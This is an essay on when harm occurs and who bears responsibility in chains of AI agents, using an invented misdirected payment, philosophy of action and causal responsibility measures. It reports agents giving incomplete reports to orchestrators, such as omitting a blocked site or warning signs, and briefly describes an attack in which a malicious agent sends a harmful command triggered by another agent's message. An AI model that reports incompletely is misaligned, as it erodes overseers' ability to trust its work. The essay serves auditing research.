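# Harm in chains of AI agents: when it occurred and who is responsible

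## A chain of agents and the moments at which harm could be dated

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by searching the web, reading files, sending messages or ordering payments. The software returns the results to the model as text. Developers now often run agents in chains. An agent called the orchestrator receives the whole task, splits it up and delegates parts of it to other agents, called specialists or subagents. These often work by calling tools, which are outside programs or services such as a search engine, a company database or a bank's payment system. The result a tool returns is called tool output. If the chain ends in a loss to somebody, the error, the decision and the damage may have occurred hours or days apart and in different companies' systems. Investigators then have to say when the loss happened, and the date they choose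 tends to suggest who is responsible.

Commercial products already work this way. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes in *Multi-agent coordination patterns* how its programming tool, Claude Code, sends subagents to search large bodies of code in the background. Its Research system works the same way, with a lead agent coordinating specialised subagents that work in parallel. The subagents can come from different companies than the lead agent. Srinivasan, in a 2026 post on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, describes a chain in which Company X's agent hands work to Company Y's, which calls Company Z's. The coordinating agent, rather than a human, chose that combination while it was running.

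### How a tool's output reaches an agent that never called the tool

Each agent works from its own context, the text the model reads when it writes its next message. The orchestrator sends the specialist a request. The specialist starts from that request and its standing instructions, calls the tool, and adds the output to its context. Then it writes an answer. Only that answer enters the orchestrator's context; the search results, warnings and failed attempts remain in the specialist's.

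*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) compares chains of this kind with a single agent that searched the web itself. Delegation keeps the orchestrator's context short, which is useful because long contexts cost more to process and can make a model's answers worse. But the orchestrator then acts on specialists' claims without seeing the evidence, so it is badly placed to judge whether to trust or overrule them. Across four models and four types of factual question, the single agent and the chain that had to delegate both answered 77% of questions about older facts correctly. On facts too recent for the models' training data, the single agent scored 75% and the chain 66%. In one run, the orchestrator told a specialist to fetch growth figures from the World Bank's website, which blocked automated visitors. The specialist didn't report this, so the orchestrator kept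 sending requests that failed for the same reason. In another run, the orchestrator rejected a specialist's correct publication date for a novel because it seemed to recall a later one.

An agent's report may omit the details a careful reader would have wanted. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, found that a weaker specialist's report often left out signs that a record was unreliable, though the orchestrator noticed those signs when it read the record itself.

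Anyone who reconstructs such a run starts from the trace, the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results, in which each entry is a step. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Agents* that a trace records what each step did, but the reader has to infer what the step relied on. They describe a log that shows one agent's call to an outside service but not that a second agent had asked for it. Even less is visible when the agents belong to different companies. A2A, a protocol through which agents from different providers exchange tasks, treats the other agent as opaque. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the caller gets a task number, the states the task passes through and a card that describes the other agent, but cannot see that agent's tools, memory or plan.

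### Harm, task failure and hazard

Harm is the injury or loss itself, not the act that led to it. A task failure is a run that misses its goal, whether or not anyone is worse off. The wrong dates and growth figures in the experiment by Stojanovska and colleagues were task failures that harmed nobody. Harm can also occur without a task failure. Nian and colleagues imagine a company's agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. The task succeeded by a simple measure of completion, because the agent sent the email.

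Most experiments on chains of agents measure task failure rather than injury, which researchers can't produce by the thousand and score automatically as they can task failures. Findings about where a run went wrong apply to injuries only if injuries arise in the same way.

In *Name it to tame it*, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, proposes defining an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm, and an AI hazard as one in which the harm is only potential. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported cases, also accepts cases of near harm. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, describe these as cases where a chain of events could readily have hurt someone but something outside the system stopped it. A case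 usually does not qualify if the system's own safeguard stopped the chain. Model errors that stay inside testing usually do not qualify either, which keeps nearly all laboratory results out of the archive.

### An invented payment

In a hypothetical case, a company owes a supplier $40,000 and leaves the payment to an orchestrator. An outside firm runs the record service that holds the supplier's bank details.

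| Time | Event | Candidate moment |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Friday | Someone enters a wrong account number in the record service | |
| Monday 09:00 | The orchestrator asks a specialist for the supplier's bank details | Delegation |
| 09:01 | The specialist calls the record service | Tool call |
| 09:02 | The service returns the wrong account number | Tool call (its result) |
| 09:03 | The specialist passes the number on unchecked | |
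| 09:05 | The orchestrator orders a payment of $40,000 to that account | Action |
| 17:00 | The payment settles, and the company can no longer recall it | Harm |
| Thursday | The supplier complains that no money has arrived | |

The record service's clock runs four minutes fast, so its log puts the specialist's call at 09:05 and the reply at 09:06. An investigator who merged the two companies' logs by timestamp would see the wrong number returned a minute after the orchestrator used it. The specialist's trace, which holds both the request and the reply, would show the correct order. If the specialist belonged to a third company that kept no trace, the investigator might never learn that the order was wrong.

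### The four candidate moments

The argument for dating the harm to the delegation is that the company's system gave up direct access to the facts at 09:00. The orchestrator decided what to ask, whom to ask and what to leave out, and it did not ask for a check. Requests can also contain errors. Stojanovska and colleagues found orchestrators adding false details to the questions they passed down, as when one asked for the release year of a film called *The Calamity Club*, which is a book. In the payment case, though, the request was sound. It would have led to a correct payment if the record had been correct, and the orchestrator would have received the same wrong number if it had queried the service itself.

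The harm could be dated to the tool call at 09:02 because this step is the origin, the earliest step at which the error that led to the outcome entered the run. If the account number had been right there and everything else had stayed the same, the supplier would have been paid. But nobody had lost anything yet when the wrong number came back. The specialist then had a minute to compare it with an old invoice, so the unchecked handover at 09:03 could arguably count as a separate moment. It is also a little odd to date a $40,000 loss to a routine lookup that the service may have answered the same way for other customers without harm.

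The chain first acts on the outside world at 09:05, when the order goes to the bank. Before that there are only messages. People tend to say that a payment went wrong when somebody sent it, which supports dating the harm to this moment. The AI Incident Database follows a similar practice in a related kind of case. When a lawyer files a court document with invented citations, Atherton and McGregor date the incident to the filing, not to the drafting or the judge's reaction. The problem with using the action as the date is that the company could still undo it. If a clerk at the bank had noticed the mismatch at 14:00 and stopped the transfer, the event would be a near harm under the database's rule and would look more like a hazard under the OECD's definitions, even though the orchestrator's conduct at 09:05 would have been exactly the same.

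There is a case for dating the harm to 17:00, when the payment settles. The company cannot avert the loss after that, and under any definition that requires actual harm, no incident has occurred before it. Yet no agent in the chain did anything at 17:00. The bank's timetable fixed the hour, and if the bank had settled at midnight, the harm would have occurred then, with no change in anyone's behaviour. The time of the harm also depends on who is harmed. The company loses its money at 17:00, while the supplier is arguably no worse off until its invoice falls due. In fraud cases, which raise a version of this problem, Atherton and McGregor allow a scam to begin when the deceptive material reaches its target, before any money moves.

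### Dates before the delegation and after the harm

The false number was already in the record service on Friday, three days before any agent used it. Whoever entered it, by mistake or on purpose, made the only error in the story that is plainly about the supplier, and any customer who looked the supplier up over the weekend would have received it. But a bad record can go unused for years, and if someone had corrected this one on Sunday, there would have been no harm.

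The Friday date also raises a doubt about whether the AI agents matter here at all. Atherton and McGregor admit a case to their archive only if it passes a version of the but-for test, the question whether the harm would have happened without a given event. They ask whether this harm would probably have occurred in substantially the same way without the AI system. A clerk who copied account numbers from the same service would have sent the money to the same wrong account. A clerk who telephoned suppliers before large payments would not. The answer depends on which clerk the orchestrator replaced, and the trace contains nothing about that. (More formal tests of causation make the comparison explicit, but they still need somebody to choose it.)

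In the invented case, people at the company had decided at some earlier, unspecified date that the orchestrator could pay without a check. If they had required a second source for account details, or a human signature above $10,000, Friday's error would probably have led to a query. Unlike the four candidate moments, this one was a human decision, which will appeal strongly to anyone troubled by Srinivasan's point that nobody chose the chain of agents. But a permission can stand for months without doing damage, and it may have no clear date. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes this difficulty in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The incident had no firm beginning, because the editors could not establish when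 the faulty components had entered the decision process, and no firm end, because some of the families had lost children to foster care.

Discovery, the moment at which a responsible person or organisation learns of the incident, comes on Thursday. Until then, nobody at the company could have investigated or warned the record service's other customers. Discovery also tends to be documented, while earlier moments may not be. The objection is that the date of discovery shows when someone learned of the incident rather than when it happened. If the supplier had kept laxer books, it would have complained in March, and discovery would have come later even though the incident was the same.

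The gap between the start of a harm and its discovery can be very long. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and found a reported start of the harm for 4,276 of them. Among incidents with both dates, the date under which a database listed the incident came a median of 117 days after the harm began. The gap was five days or less for a quarter of these incidents and 485 days or more for another quarter. The listing date can differ from the date of discovery, since a company may know about a harm long before a database lists it, but researchers often have nothing better.

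Allmendinger and colleagues studied whether companies had warned investors about a type of risk before an incident of that type occurred, and for some incidents the answer depended on which date they used. When they switched every incident to its listing date, 106 incidents moved into the group with a prior warning, because the companies had filed new documents after the harm started. The share of incidents whose risk type the companies never disclosed fell only from 50% to 47%.

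### Several questions under one

Much of the disagreement over these dates arises because people need the date for different purposes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists uses of incident information, including preventing repeats, testing safeguards and pricing insurance. An engineer trying to prevent a repeat of the payment will look first at Friday, because the bad record is still there and will mislead the next caller. The engineer will then look at the permission to pay unchecked, because other records will eventually be wrong too. An insurer pricing the loss will care more about 17:00, when the $40,000 was gone.

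The date chosen for the harm also affects the number of incidents. Suppose the service gave the same wrong number to three other companies that Monday and all three paid. Dating the harm from the corrupted record gives one incident with four victims, while dating it from the payments gives four incidents. The OECD's definition covers an "event, circumstance or series of events", which permits either count. Atherton and McGregor prefer separate records where victims and dates are independently documented, but they also allow a record for a wider bounded episode alongside records for its parts. Paeth and colleagues describe the same tension in the Dutch case, which can be counted as one scandal or as thousands of separate injuries. Whether an event is labelled an incident or a hazard can also depend on who reports it. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*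 describes an automated system that groups news articles into events and gives each event the most common classification among its articles, so it would label the payment a hazard if two out of three reports treated it as one.

A reporting deadline might run from the payment or from the day the company learned of it, which was three days later in this case.

The possible moments of harm also suggest different responsible parties. The delegation and the action suggest the company that ran the orchestrator, the tool call suggests the record service, and the handover at 09:03 suggests whoever supplied the specialist. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) considers a dispute between two organisations after one's agent delegated a task to the other's and the resulting action caused harm. It proposes a record of who asked whom that a neutral third party can verify without trusting either side. Such a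 record would settle the sequence of events on Monday morning, even though one clock was fast. It would not by itself settle who should bear the loss, because the act that makes someone responsible need not have happened when the harm did. A court could date the loss to Monday at 17:00 and still hold the company liable for a permission that its staff had granted months before.

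## Philosophical accounts of when a harmful act takes place

A court can separate the date of a loss from the act that made someone liable for it, but the question of when that act took place remains. Philosophers have argued for about fifty years over a simple case. One man shoots another at noon, and the victim dies of the wound at midnight. The gunman clearly killed him by shooting him. Yet "he killed him at noon" suggests that the victim was dead all afternoon, and "he killed him at midnight" suggests that the gunman did something at midnight, when he may have been asleep. The puzzle is called the time of a killing, after a 1971 article by the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. Most examples in this debate are imagined deaths, so the arguments concern harm rather than task failure and don't rest on experiments.

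### One act under two descriptions

Donald Davidson, an influential philosopher of action, argued in two essays from around 1970, *Agency* and *The Individuation of Events*, that the shooting and the killing are the same act. In *Agency* he imagines a queen who kills a king by pouring poison into his ear. If the killing were a further act, it would make sense to ask what else she did to bring it about, but she did nothing else after moving her hand. Davidson also denies that the killing is a longer event made up of the movement and the death. In moving her hand the queen was already doing something that caused the king's death, and to do something that causes a death is to kill. Calling the act a "killing" mentions the death but does not make it part of the act, just as calling a man "the doctor's father" does not make the doctor part of him.

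It follows that the killing is over before the victim dies. Davidson accepts this even when someone on Earth poisons a spaceship's water tank and the traveller dies on reaching Mars. He argues that people don't usually call an act a killing until the victim dies because they are in no position to do so earlier, even though the act itself finished long before. Likewise, a man can become a grandfather after his own death without anything happening to him.

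Davidson later revised part of this answer, using the example of Arthur, who hides a time bomb in a suitcase and puts it on an aeroplane. On the revised analysis, "Arthur destroyed the aeroplane" means that Arthur did something, that the aeroplane's destruction occurred, and that what he did caused it. The sentence therefore covers two events, and an answer to when Arthur destroyed the aeroplane should give two times. Arthur's *act* still occurred at a single time, when he placed the bomb.

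Davidson treats place in the same way. He discusses a real case in which two men fought on an Irish ship off the Welsh coast, and one went overboard and was lost. An Irish court convicted the other of manslaughter, and he appealed on the ground that the death had not happened on the ship. Davidson thinks the appeal rightly failed, because everything the man did to cause the death took place on board.

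### A longer event, or a separate act

The main rival view is that the killing lasts from the shot until the death. Levy (2020), in *Events, Processes, and the Time of a Killing*, calls this the Thomsonian position. It avoids the implication that a killing can end while the victim is still alive. But if the gunman dies of a heart attack a minute after firing, it implies that he goes on killing the victim after his own death, until the victim dies. Thomson herself may have been more cautious than the label suggests. Bennett (1973), in *Shooting, Killing, and Dying*, reports her as holding that no short answer to precisely when the killing happened is fully satisfactory.

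Levy tries to hold that a killing lasts until the victim dies, without implying that a killer who dies first is still acting. He compares killing to baking a cake, where a man acts in the early phase by mixing the ingredients and putting the cake in the oven, then does nothing for forty minutes while the baking continues. The killing of the king likewise continues until he dies, but the queen's action is only its first phase. Levy can then say that the queen *was killing* the king before he died, without saying that she *killed* him before he died, just as a person can be building a house that never gets built. "She was killing him" still sounds odd if the queen has gone home and the king is in hospital. Levy attributes this to most killings being quick. That may be right, but accepting it means distrusting our sense of what sounds odd in exactly the cases that caused the problem.

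Alvin Goldman, in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), divided acts more finely than either side. He held that an act is a person's having a certain property at a certain time. Shooting someone and killing someone are different properties, so they are different acts, even when a person does one by doing the other. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* attributes a similar view of events in general to Jaegwon Kim.) Goldman called the relation between such acts generation. Pulling the trigger generates the shooting, which generates the killing. One of his arguments is that if two descriptions pick out the same act, whatever is true of it under one should be true under the other. Pulling the trigger caused the gun to fire, but it seems false that killing the man caused the gun to fire. Elizabeth Anscombe, who shared Davidson's view, answered that the second statement is only badly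 worded, because the act that turned out to be the killing did cause the gun to fire.

If Goldman is right that the shooting and the killing are two acts, they need not happen at the same time, but that does not settle when the killing happens. *Actions and Events* (1975) also distinguishes a shooting from the killing it causes, and it treats John's closing a door as the same event as the door's becoming closed. If killing works the same way, then killing a man is the same event as his becoming dead, and the killing happens at midnight, when the gunman might himself be asleep or dead.

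In *When Did the Killing Occur?*, Sandis (2006) rejects both the early and the late date. He argues that a killing has a time and a place, but that we can't specify them as precisely as we can for a shooting. On this view, the most precise correct answer might be that the killing happened that day.

### An act that becomes a killing

Bennett agrees with Davidson that there is only one act, but holds that it is not yet a killing while the victim is alive. In his example, A shoots B in a duel at dawn and B dies at dusk. At noon B is still alive, so nobody has yet killed him. But A may already be dead by then, so the killing cannot require anything more from him. Bennett concludes that A's only act was the shooting, which ended at dawn and acquired the characteristic of being a killing when B died.

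Bennett's other examples make this more plausible. Richard Wagner's mother gave birth in 1813 to the composer of the opera *Parsifal*, but nobody could truly have described the birth that way until he finished the opera around 1880. Similarly, an insult can become famous after the speaker has left the room. Bennett also appeals to legal practice. If A shoots B, prosecutors may charge A with assault and change the charge to homicide when B dies, even though A has done nothing more.

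One might reply that the shot had the property of causing B's death all along, and that only people's knowledge changed at dusk. That is plausible if B was certain to die from the start, and less plausible if a surgeon could have saved B at noon. Bennett partly allows for the reply, since he accepts that A is killing B while shooting when death is inevitable and follows almost at once. A stranger consequence is that there is a time when B's killing has occurred although nobody has yet killed B. Bennett admits that this sounds very peculiar without an explanation. His preferred wording, that an act had occurred which would later become the killing, seems clear enough.

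### The dates these views give for the payment

In the invented payment case, the orchestrator sent $40,000 to a wrong account and the transfer became irrevocable some hours later. If the order is the counterpart of the shot and the settlement the counterpart of the death, the accounts give these dates:

| Account | What the harmful act is | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | The payment order, described by its effect | 09:05 |
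| Thomson, as usually read | One event from the order to the settlement | 09:05 to 17:00 |
| Goldman | An act distinct from the order, which the order generates | Open; 17:00 if the act is the same event as the company's coming to lose the money |
| Bennett | The order, which later becomes the causing of a loss | 09:05, but a causing of loss only from 17:00 |
| Levy | The opening phase of a longer process | Action over at 09:05; process complete at 17:00 |
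| Sandis | An act that we can date only roughly | Monday |

All sides in this debate can agree that the order went out at 09:05 and that the money was gone at 17:00. They disagree about which part of the day the phrase "causing the loss" refers to. An investigator can adopt any of these conventions as long as the whole report keeps to it. If the bank had settled after midnight, a report that dated some payments by the order and others by the settlement could put two identical errors on different days. A form with a single box for the date of the incident also forces a choice that the facts don't require. Davidson's revised analysis suggests the simplest remedy, which is to record the time of the act, the time of the loss and the claim that the act caused the loss.

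Bennett's wording is especially useful for the hours in between. At 14:00 a clerk could still have stopped the transfer, so it was an open question whether the order would cost the company anything. A report written at that hour could describe an act that might yet become the cause of a loss, and its author would not have to change the date of the act once the money was gone. If the clerk had stepped in, Levy could say that the company was losing its money and then didn't lose it. Had the bank settled in two seconds, hardly anyone would have needed the distinction. (An older rule in American law, which looks to the last event needed for liability, would point to 17:00.)

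### Several actors

In the shooting case, there is one killer, who did nothing more to bring about the death after he fired the gun. In the payment case, a false entry on Friday, a request, a lookup, an unchecked handover and an order each helped to cause the loss, and different parties were responsible for them. On Davidson's account, an actor causes whatever his acts cause, so each of the five acts could count as a causing of the loss, with its own date. On Thomson's view, there would be five overlapping events that all end at 17:00, and on Bennett's, five acts that all became harmful at that moment. These theories explain how an act relates to its own consequences. They were not designed for comparing several acts that share a consequence, and they can't be used to determine which act in the chain matters most.

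In a footnote, Davidson describes a case in which Jones deliberately gets Smith to shoot Clifford dead, and Smith does so deliberately. Jones certainly did not shoot Clifford, but Davidson says that we may or may not want to say that Jones killed him, and he does not settle the question. The same question arises at each handover in a chain where one agent asks for information, another looks it up, and the first then makes a payment.

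It is also unclear which of the five are acts. For Davidson, someone acts only if what they do is intentional under some description. A mistake can meet this condition. A naval officer who sinks a battleship he mistook for another has still acted, because he meant to fire at the ship in front of him. Similarly, if an orchestrator can intend to pay a supplier, then paying a stranger by mistake was its act, and it took place at 09:05. If software has no intentions, the order is more like a gun going off, which is the result of someone's act of pulling the trigger. The investigator must then look for something a person did, such as the Friday entry, the instruction to pay the supplier or the earlier decision to allow payments without a check. The date of the harmful act could therefore move back by months depending on whether software can have intentions, even though the trace stays the same.

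### When a failure to check happens

The shooting case also has no equivalent of the specialist's failure to check. The specialist had the wrong number from 09:02 to 09:03 and did not compare it with an old invoice. Davidson counts standing still among the things a person can do, so a deliberate decision not to check could have happened at a particular time, like any other act. But the specialist may never have considered checking, in which case no event during that minute could be the failure.

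The omission is hard to date. A check first became possible at 09:02, but the specialist still had time ten seconds later, so it seems wrong to say that it had already failed by then. The handover at 09:03 seems a better candidate, but the specialist could still have sent a correction at 09:04, and the company could have recalled the payment at any time that afternoon. Dating the omission to the whole interval is accurate but doesn't identify a moment, and the interval gets longer with every later chance to put things right. Someone who thinks that an omission is only the absence of an event may deny that it has a date, and date only the loss that followed.

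A failure to act is easier to date when there is a deadline. If a nurse must give a patient a dose by ten o'clock and doesn't, her earlier inaction becomes a failure when the deadline passes, so Bennett's idea applies quite well. If the company had required specialists to verify bank details before reporting them, the failure would date from 09:03. If it had required the orchestrator to verify them before paying, the failure would date from 09:05, and if it had required staff to review each day's payments before settlement, it would date from 17:00.

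Such rules also determine who failed. Without them, the specialist, the orchestrator, the record service, the bank's clerk and even the supplier, who had no reason to check the number, all equally failed to check it on Monday. The company in the example had no such rule, because its staff had allowed the orchestrator to pay without a check. Its trace could show how long the number went unchecked, but not when anyone failed to check it.

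## Causal models of which link produced the harm

Several acts and omissions contributed to the $40,000 loss, but their dates do not show how much each one mattered. Computer scientists study that question with structural causal models, which describe a case with variables and equations. An investigator can change one event in the model, recalculate what follows, and see whether the loss still occurs. Most examples in this literature are invented cases of death or injury, while most of its experiments concern task failures, such as lost card games.

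### The payment as a set of equations

Four variables are enough for a simple model of the payment case. Each is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

- R: the record service returns the wrong account number.
- S: the specialist passes the number on without checking it.
- O: the orchestrator orders the payment without checking it.
- L: the $40,000 goes to the wrong account.

If either check would have exposed the false number, the equation for the loss is L = R × S × O. R, S and O determine L, but changing L doesn't change them. If a bank clerk stops the transfer, for example, L becomes 0, but the record is still wrong. Anything the investigator takes for granted, such as the bank's software working normally, cannot count as a cause in the model.

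To apply the but-for test, the investigator sets one variable to 0 and leaves the others alone. A correct record would have prevented the loss, and so would a check by the specialist or by the orchestrator. Each event was necessary, so all three correctly pass the test, and it can't be used to choose among them. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives the parallel case of a forest fire that needed both a lightning strike and an arsonist's match.

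### Two services with the same wrong number

Suppose instead that the specialist consults two record services, A and B, because the company does not want to miss a supplier's change of bank. The specialist reports a new account number if either service lists one. On Monday both list the same false number. Let U stand for paying without any check, and A and B for the two services' wrong answers. The equation is now L = U × max(A, B), where max(A, B) is 1 if at least one answer is wrong.

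The unchecked payment still passes the but-for test, but neither wrong answer does. If either A or B had been right, the other's false number would have led to the same payment. Yet the false number came only from A and B. If every cause had to pass the but-for test, a careless service could escape responsibility because another service had been careless too. Philosophers call such cases overdetermination.

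Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual causation in 2001 that covers these cases. (Actual causation concerns what caused this particular loss, rather than what tends to cause losses.) An event, or a set of events, is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. Without the event, the outcome would not have happened, given some permitted assumption about the other variables.
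3. The set contains nothing superfluous. Otherwise "dropping a match and sneezing" could be the cause of a forest fire.

The main difficulty is deciding which suppositions the second condition should allow. The 2001 version allows the investigator to suppose that B answered correctly. The loss then depends on A, since it occurs only if A answers wrongly. To limit such suppositions, the definition also requires that A's wrong answer still lead to the loss when B is supposed correct, even if any of the events between A's answer and the loss are restored to their actual values. Both wrong answers meet these conditions, so each is a cause.

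The 2001 version counted too many things as causes. In a counterexample from Hopkins and Pearl, one man loads another's gun, the second man never fires it, and a third shoots a prisoner dead with his own gun. Under that version, the loading is a cause of the death, because the death would have depended on it if the second man had fired and the third had not. Halpern and Pearl tightened the definition in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. In his modified version, an investigator who changes the candidate cause may hold some other events fixed as they actually happened, but may no longer suppose that they happened differently.

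Correcting one answer while the other stays wrong doesn't avert the loss, so neither answer is a cause by itself. Correcting both does avert it, so the pair is a cause and each answer is part of a cause. The unchecked payment is a cause on its own. Under the earlier versions, each of the three events is a cause, so the 2015 version better separates an event that was necessary from events that had a substitute. Halpern doesn't claim to have found the one right definition. He thinks nobody can prove that a definition is the right one, and that it can only be shown to be useful.

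### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* replaces the yes-or-no verdict on causation with a degree of responsibility. The degree is 0 for an event that is not a cause and 1/(k+1) for one that is, where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that event. In an election won 6–5, each of the winner's voters has degree 1, because any one of them could have changed the result. In an election won 11–0, five others must switch before any single vote matters, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

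The unchecked payment in the two-service case is critical without any other change, so k is 0 and its degree of responsibility is 1. Service A's answer becomes critical after one change, correcting service B's answer, so its degree is 1/2, and B's is the same. The three degrees add up to 2, so they are not shares of the loss, and a degree of 1 does not mean that one party should pay for all of it. In the original case with one service, the wrong record and the two missing checks each have degree 1, so this measure doesn't rank them.

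Responsibility in this sense does not depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility an agent could have expected its act to have, given the information it had beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle holds live bullets. The marksman with that rifle has responsibility 1 and the others have 0. If every marksman thinks each of the ten rifles is equally likely to be the loaded one, they all have a degree of blame of 1/10.

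Suppose the company in the one-service case knows from experience that one supplier record in 200 is wrong. Paying without a check then has responsibility 1 for the loss but a degree of blame of only 1/200. Now suppose the service had warned its callers that one in ten of its recent changes was false, and the specialist left the warning out of its report. The degree of blame is still 1/200 based on what was in the orchestrator's context, but it is 1/10 based on what the company could have learned from its specialist. Chockler and Halpern discuss the same problem using the example of a doctor who does not know that a drug is dangerous to people with high blood pressure. They leave lawyers to argue whether blame should be based on what the doctor knew or what the doctor should have known.

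Neither number measures moral responsibility, since neither depends on the agent's intentions or on what else it could have done. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), which proposes a system for auditing chains of agents and robots, describes an attack in which a malicious agent sends a harmful command only when a colleague's ordinary message is present. The harm would not have occurred without that message, so its innocent sender gets a degree of responsibility of 1. The proposed system therefore finds an agent culpable only if it also breached a registered duty.

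### Dividing the loss into shares

An insurer who wants to divide the $40,000 needs numbers that add up to the whole. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, supplies them. Imagine adding the three events one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, one event completes the conditions for the loss:

| Order | Event that completes the conditions |
|---|---|
| U, A, B | A |
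| U, B, A | B |
| A, U, B | U |
| B, U, A | U |
| A, B, U | U |
| B, A, U | U |

An event's Shapley share is the fraction of orders in which it completes the conditions. The unchecked payment gets 4/6, or 2/3, and each wrong answer gets 1/6. In general, the share of event i is

Σ [|J|! (n − |J| − 1)! / n!] × [v(J and i) − v(J)]

where n is the number of events, |J| is the number of events in J, and the sum runs over every set J that leaves out i. In this case v is 1 if the events in the set are enough for the loss and 0 if they are not.

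| | Unchecked payment | Service A's answer | Service B's answer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Passes | Fails | Fails | |
| 2015 definition | Cause | Part of a cause | Part of a cause | |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Shapley share | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |

The two measures differ because a degree of responsibility depends on how far one event was from being critical, whereas Shapley shares divide a fixed total. With a single service, the unchecked payment and the wrong answer would each have responsibility 1 and a share of 1/2. Adding a second service with the same error leaves the payment's responsibility at 1 but raises its share to 2/3, and with ten such services the share would be 10/11. An engineer may find this reasonable, since the check was the one safeguard that would have caught every error. It is harder to defend as a way of dividing the loss,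 because the company would pay more if more of its data services were careless, even though its own conduct was the same.

In practice, checks catch only some errors, and the Shapley value can reflect this. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, consider two self-driving cars that crash at a snowy junction because neither brakes. Braking would have failed with probability 0.2 for one car and 0.6 for the other. The car with the better chance of stopping gets a share of 0.64 and the other 0.24. Mu and Najib assign the remaining 0.12 to nobody because it is the chance that the cars would have crashed even if both had braked. By the same method, if the company's check would have caught only 80% of false numbers, the unchecked payment's share in the case with one service would fall from 1/2 to 0.4, and the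 wrong answer's share would rise to 0.6.

### Decisions made in sequence

The equations above don't include agents reacting to one another. In a real chain, one agent's output affects what the next agent does, so changing an early step may change the later ones. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) extends causal models to settings like this, where several agents act over time and each sees only part of the situation.

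They argue that the Halpern-Pearl definition gives a wrong answer in one of their examples. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies. If the investigator holds the poison fixed in the wine and moves the antidote there, the victim lives, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome. A similar problem could arise in the payment case if an attacker saw which record service the specialist was about to query and corrupted that one. Holding the attack fixed would make the specialist's choice of service a cause of the loss, although the other choice would have led to the same loss.

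Triantafyllou and colleagues divide a set of actions that passes the but-for test according to what each agent knew when it acted. An action belongs to the cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined alternative. Otherwise, the action is a condition under which the cause operates. The bodyguard's choice is excluded from the cause because changing the assassin's action would have been enough to save the victim.

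Triantafyllou and colleagues also found that an agent can lower its degree of responsibility by being more prone to mistakes. Suppose an orchestrator would have made the unchecked payment at 09:10 if it had not made it at 09:05. Both decisions would have to change to avert the loss, so the 09:05 decision may have a degree of only 1/2 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. The measures that Triantafyllou and colleagues propose do not lower an agent's degree because of other mistakes it would have made, so the degree stays at 1.

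They tested the definitions on 250 games of a team card game that the agents had lost or drawn, so the outcomes were task failures. In most games where the agents took 12 actions, the 2015 definition classified at least two actions as parts of causes when they were only conditions under the new account. Correcting such errors substantially changed the agents' degrees of responsibility in some games. The choice of measure also affected responsibility, most of which moved from one player to the other in one five-round 0–0 draw as the measures took more of the possible corrections into account. The experiments assumed complete knowledge of the game and of how each agent plays, which an investigator of a real chain would rarely have.

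Later work makes the calculations more efficient and more detailed. The 2022 experiments searched all possible alternative actions. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) instead uses Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on promising alternatives. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) measures how much of an action's effect passes through a chosen group of other agents. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) separates the effect that passes through other agents' actions from the effect that passes through the state of the environment. In the payment case, the specialist's report affected the loss only through the orchestrator's order.

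Du and Chen bring these ideas closer to working systems. Audita applies the 2015 definition to signed messages between agents, and it flags an agent that merely relays what it received as a "conduit", which would describe the specialist in the payment case. On chains of language models solving school mathematics problems, Audita cut the error in assigning responsibility to about a third of that of a language-model judge. On a benchmark modelled on real robot accidents, it recovered the responsibility that Du and Chen had planted. These results show that the calculation works when the record contains every influence and the system can be rerun exactly. (Replay methods, which estimate such quantities by experiment, face the same difficulty.)

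### When one wrong answer makes the other irrelevant

In the two-service case, the two wrong answers contributed equally. Suppose instead that the specialist reads A's answer first and stops as soon as it finds a new account number. It never reads B's answer, but would have if A had listed no change. A's answer seems to be the cause and B's does not, yet A's still fails the but-for test. In the standard example of this problem, called preemption, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later.

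The equation L = U × max(A, B) does not distinguish between the two answers, so the investigator must add variables for which answer the specialist used. If the investigator holds fixed that the specialist did not use B's answer and corrects A's, no false number reaches the orchestrator, so A's answer is a cause. Correcting B's answer changes nothing, whatever else is held fixed. One could object that the investigator has built the verdict into the model. Halpern (2014) replies in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that courts argue in the same way. To show whose shot killed a man, a lawyer presents evidence such as the side on which the bullet entered, and the extra variable represents that evidence.

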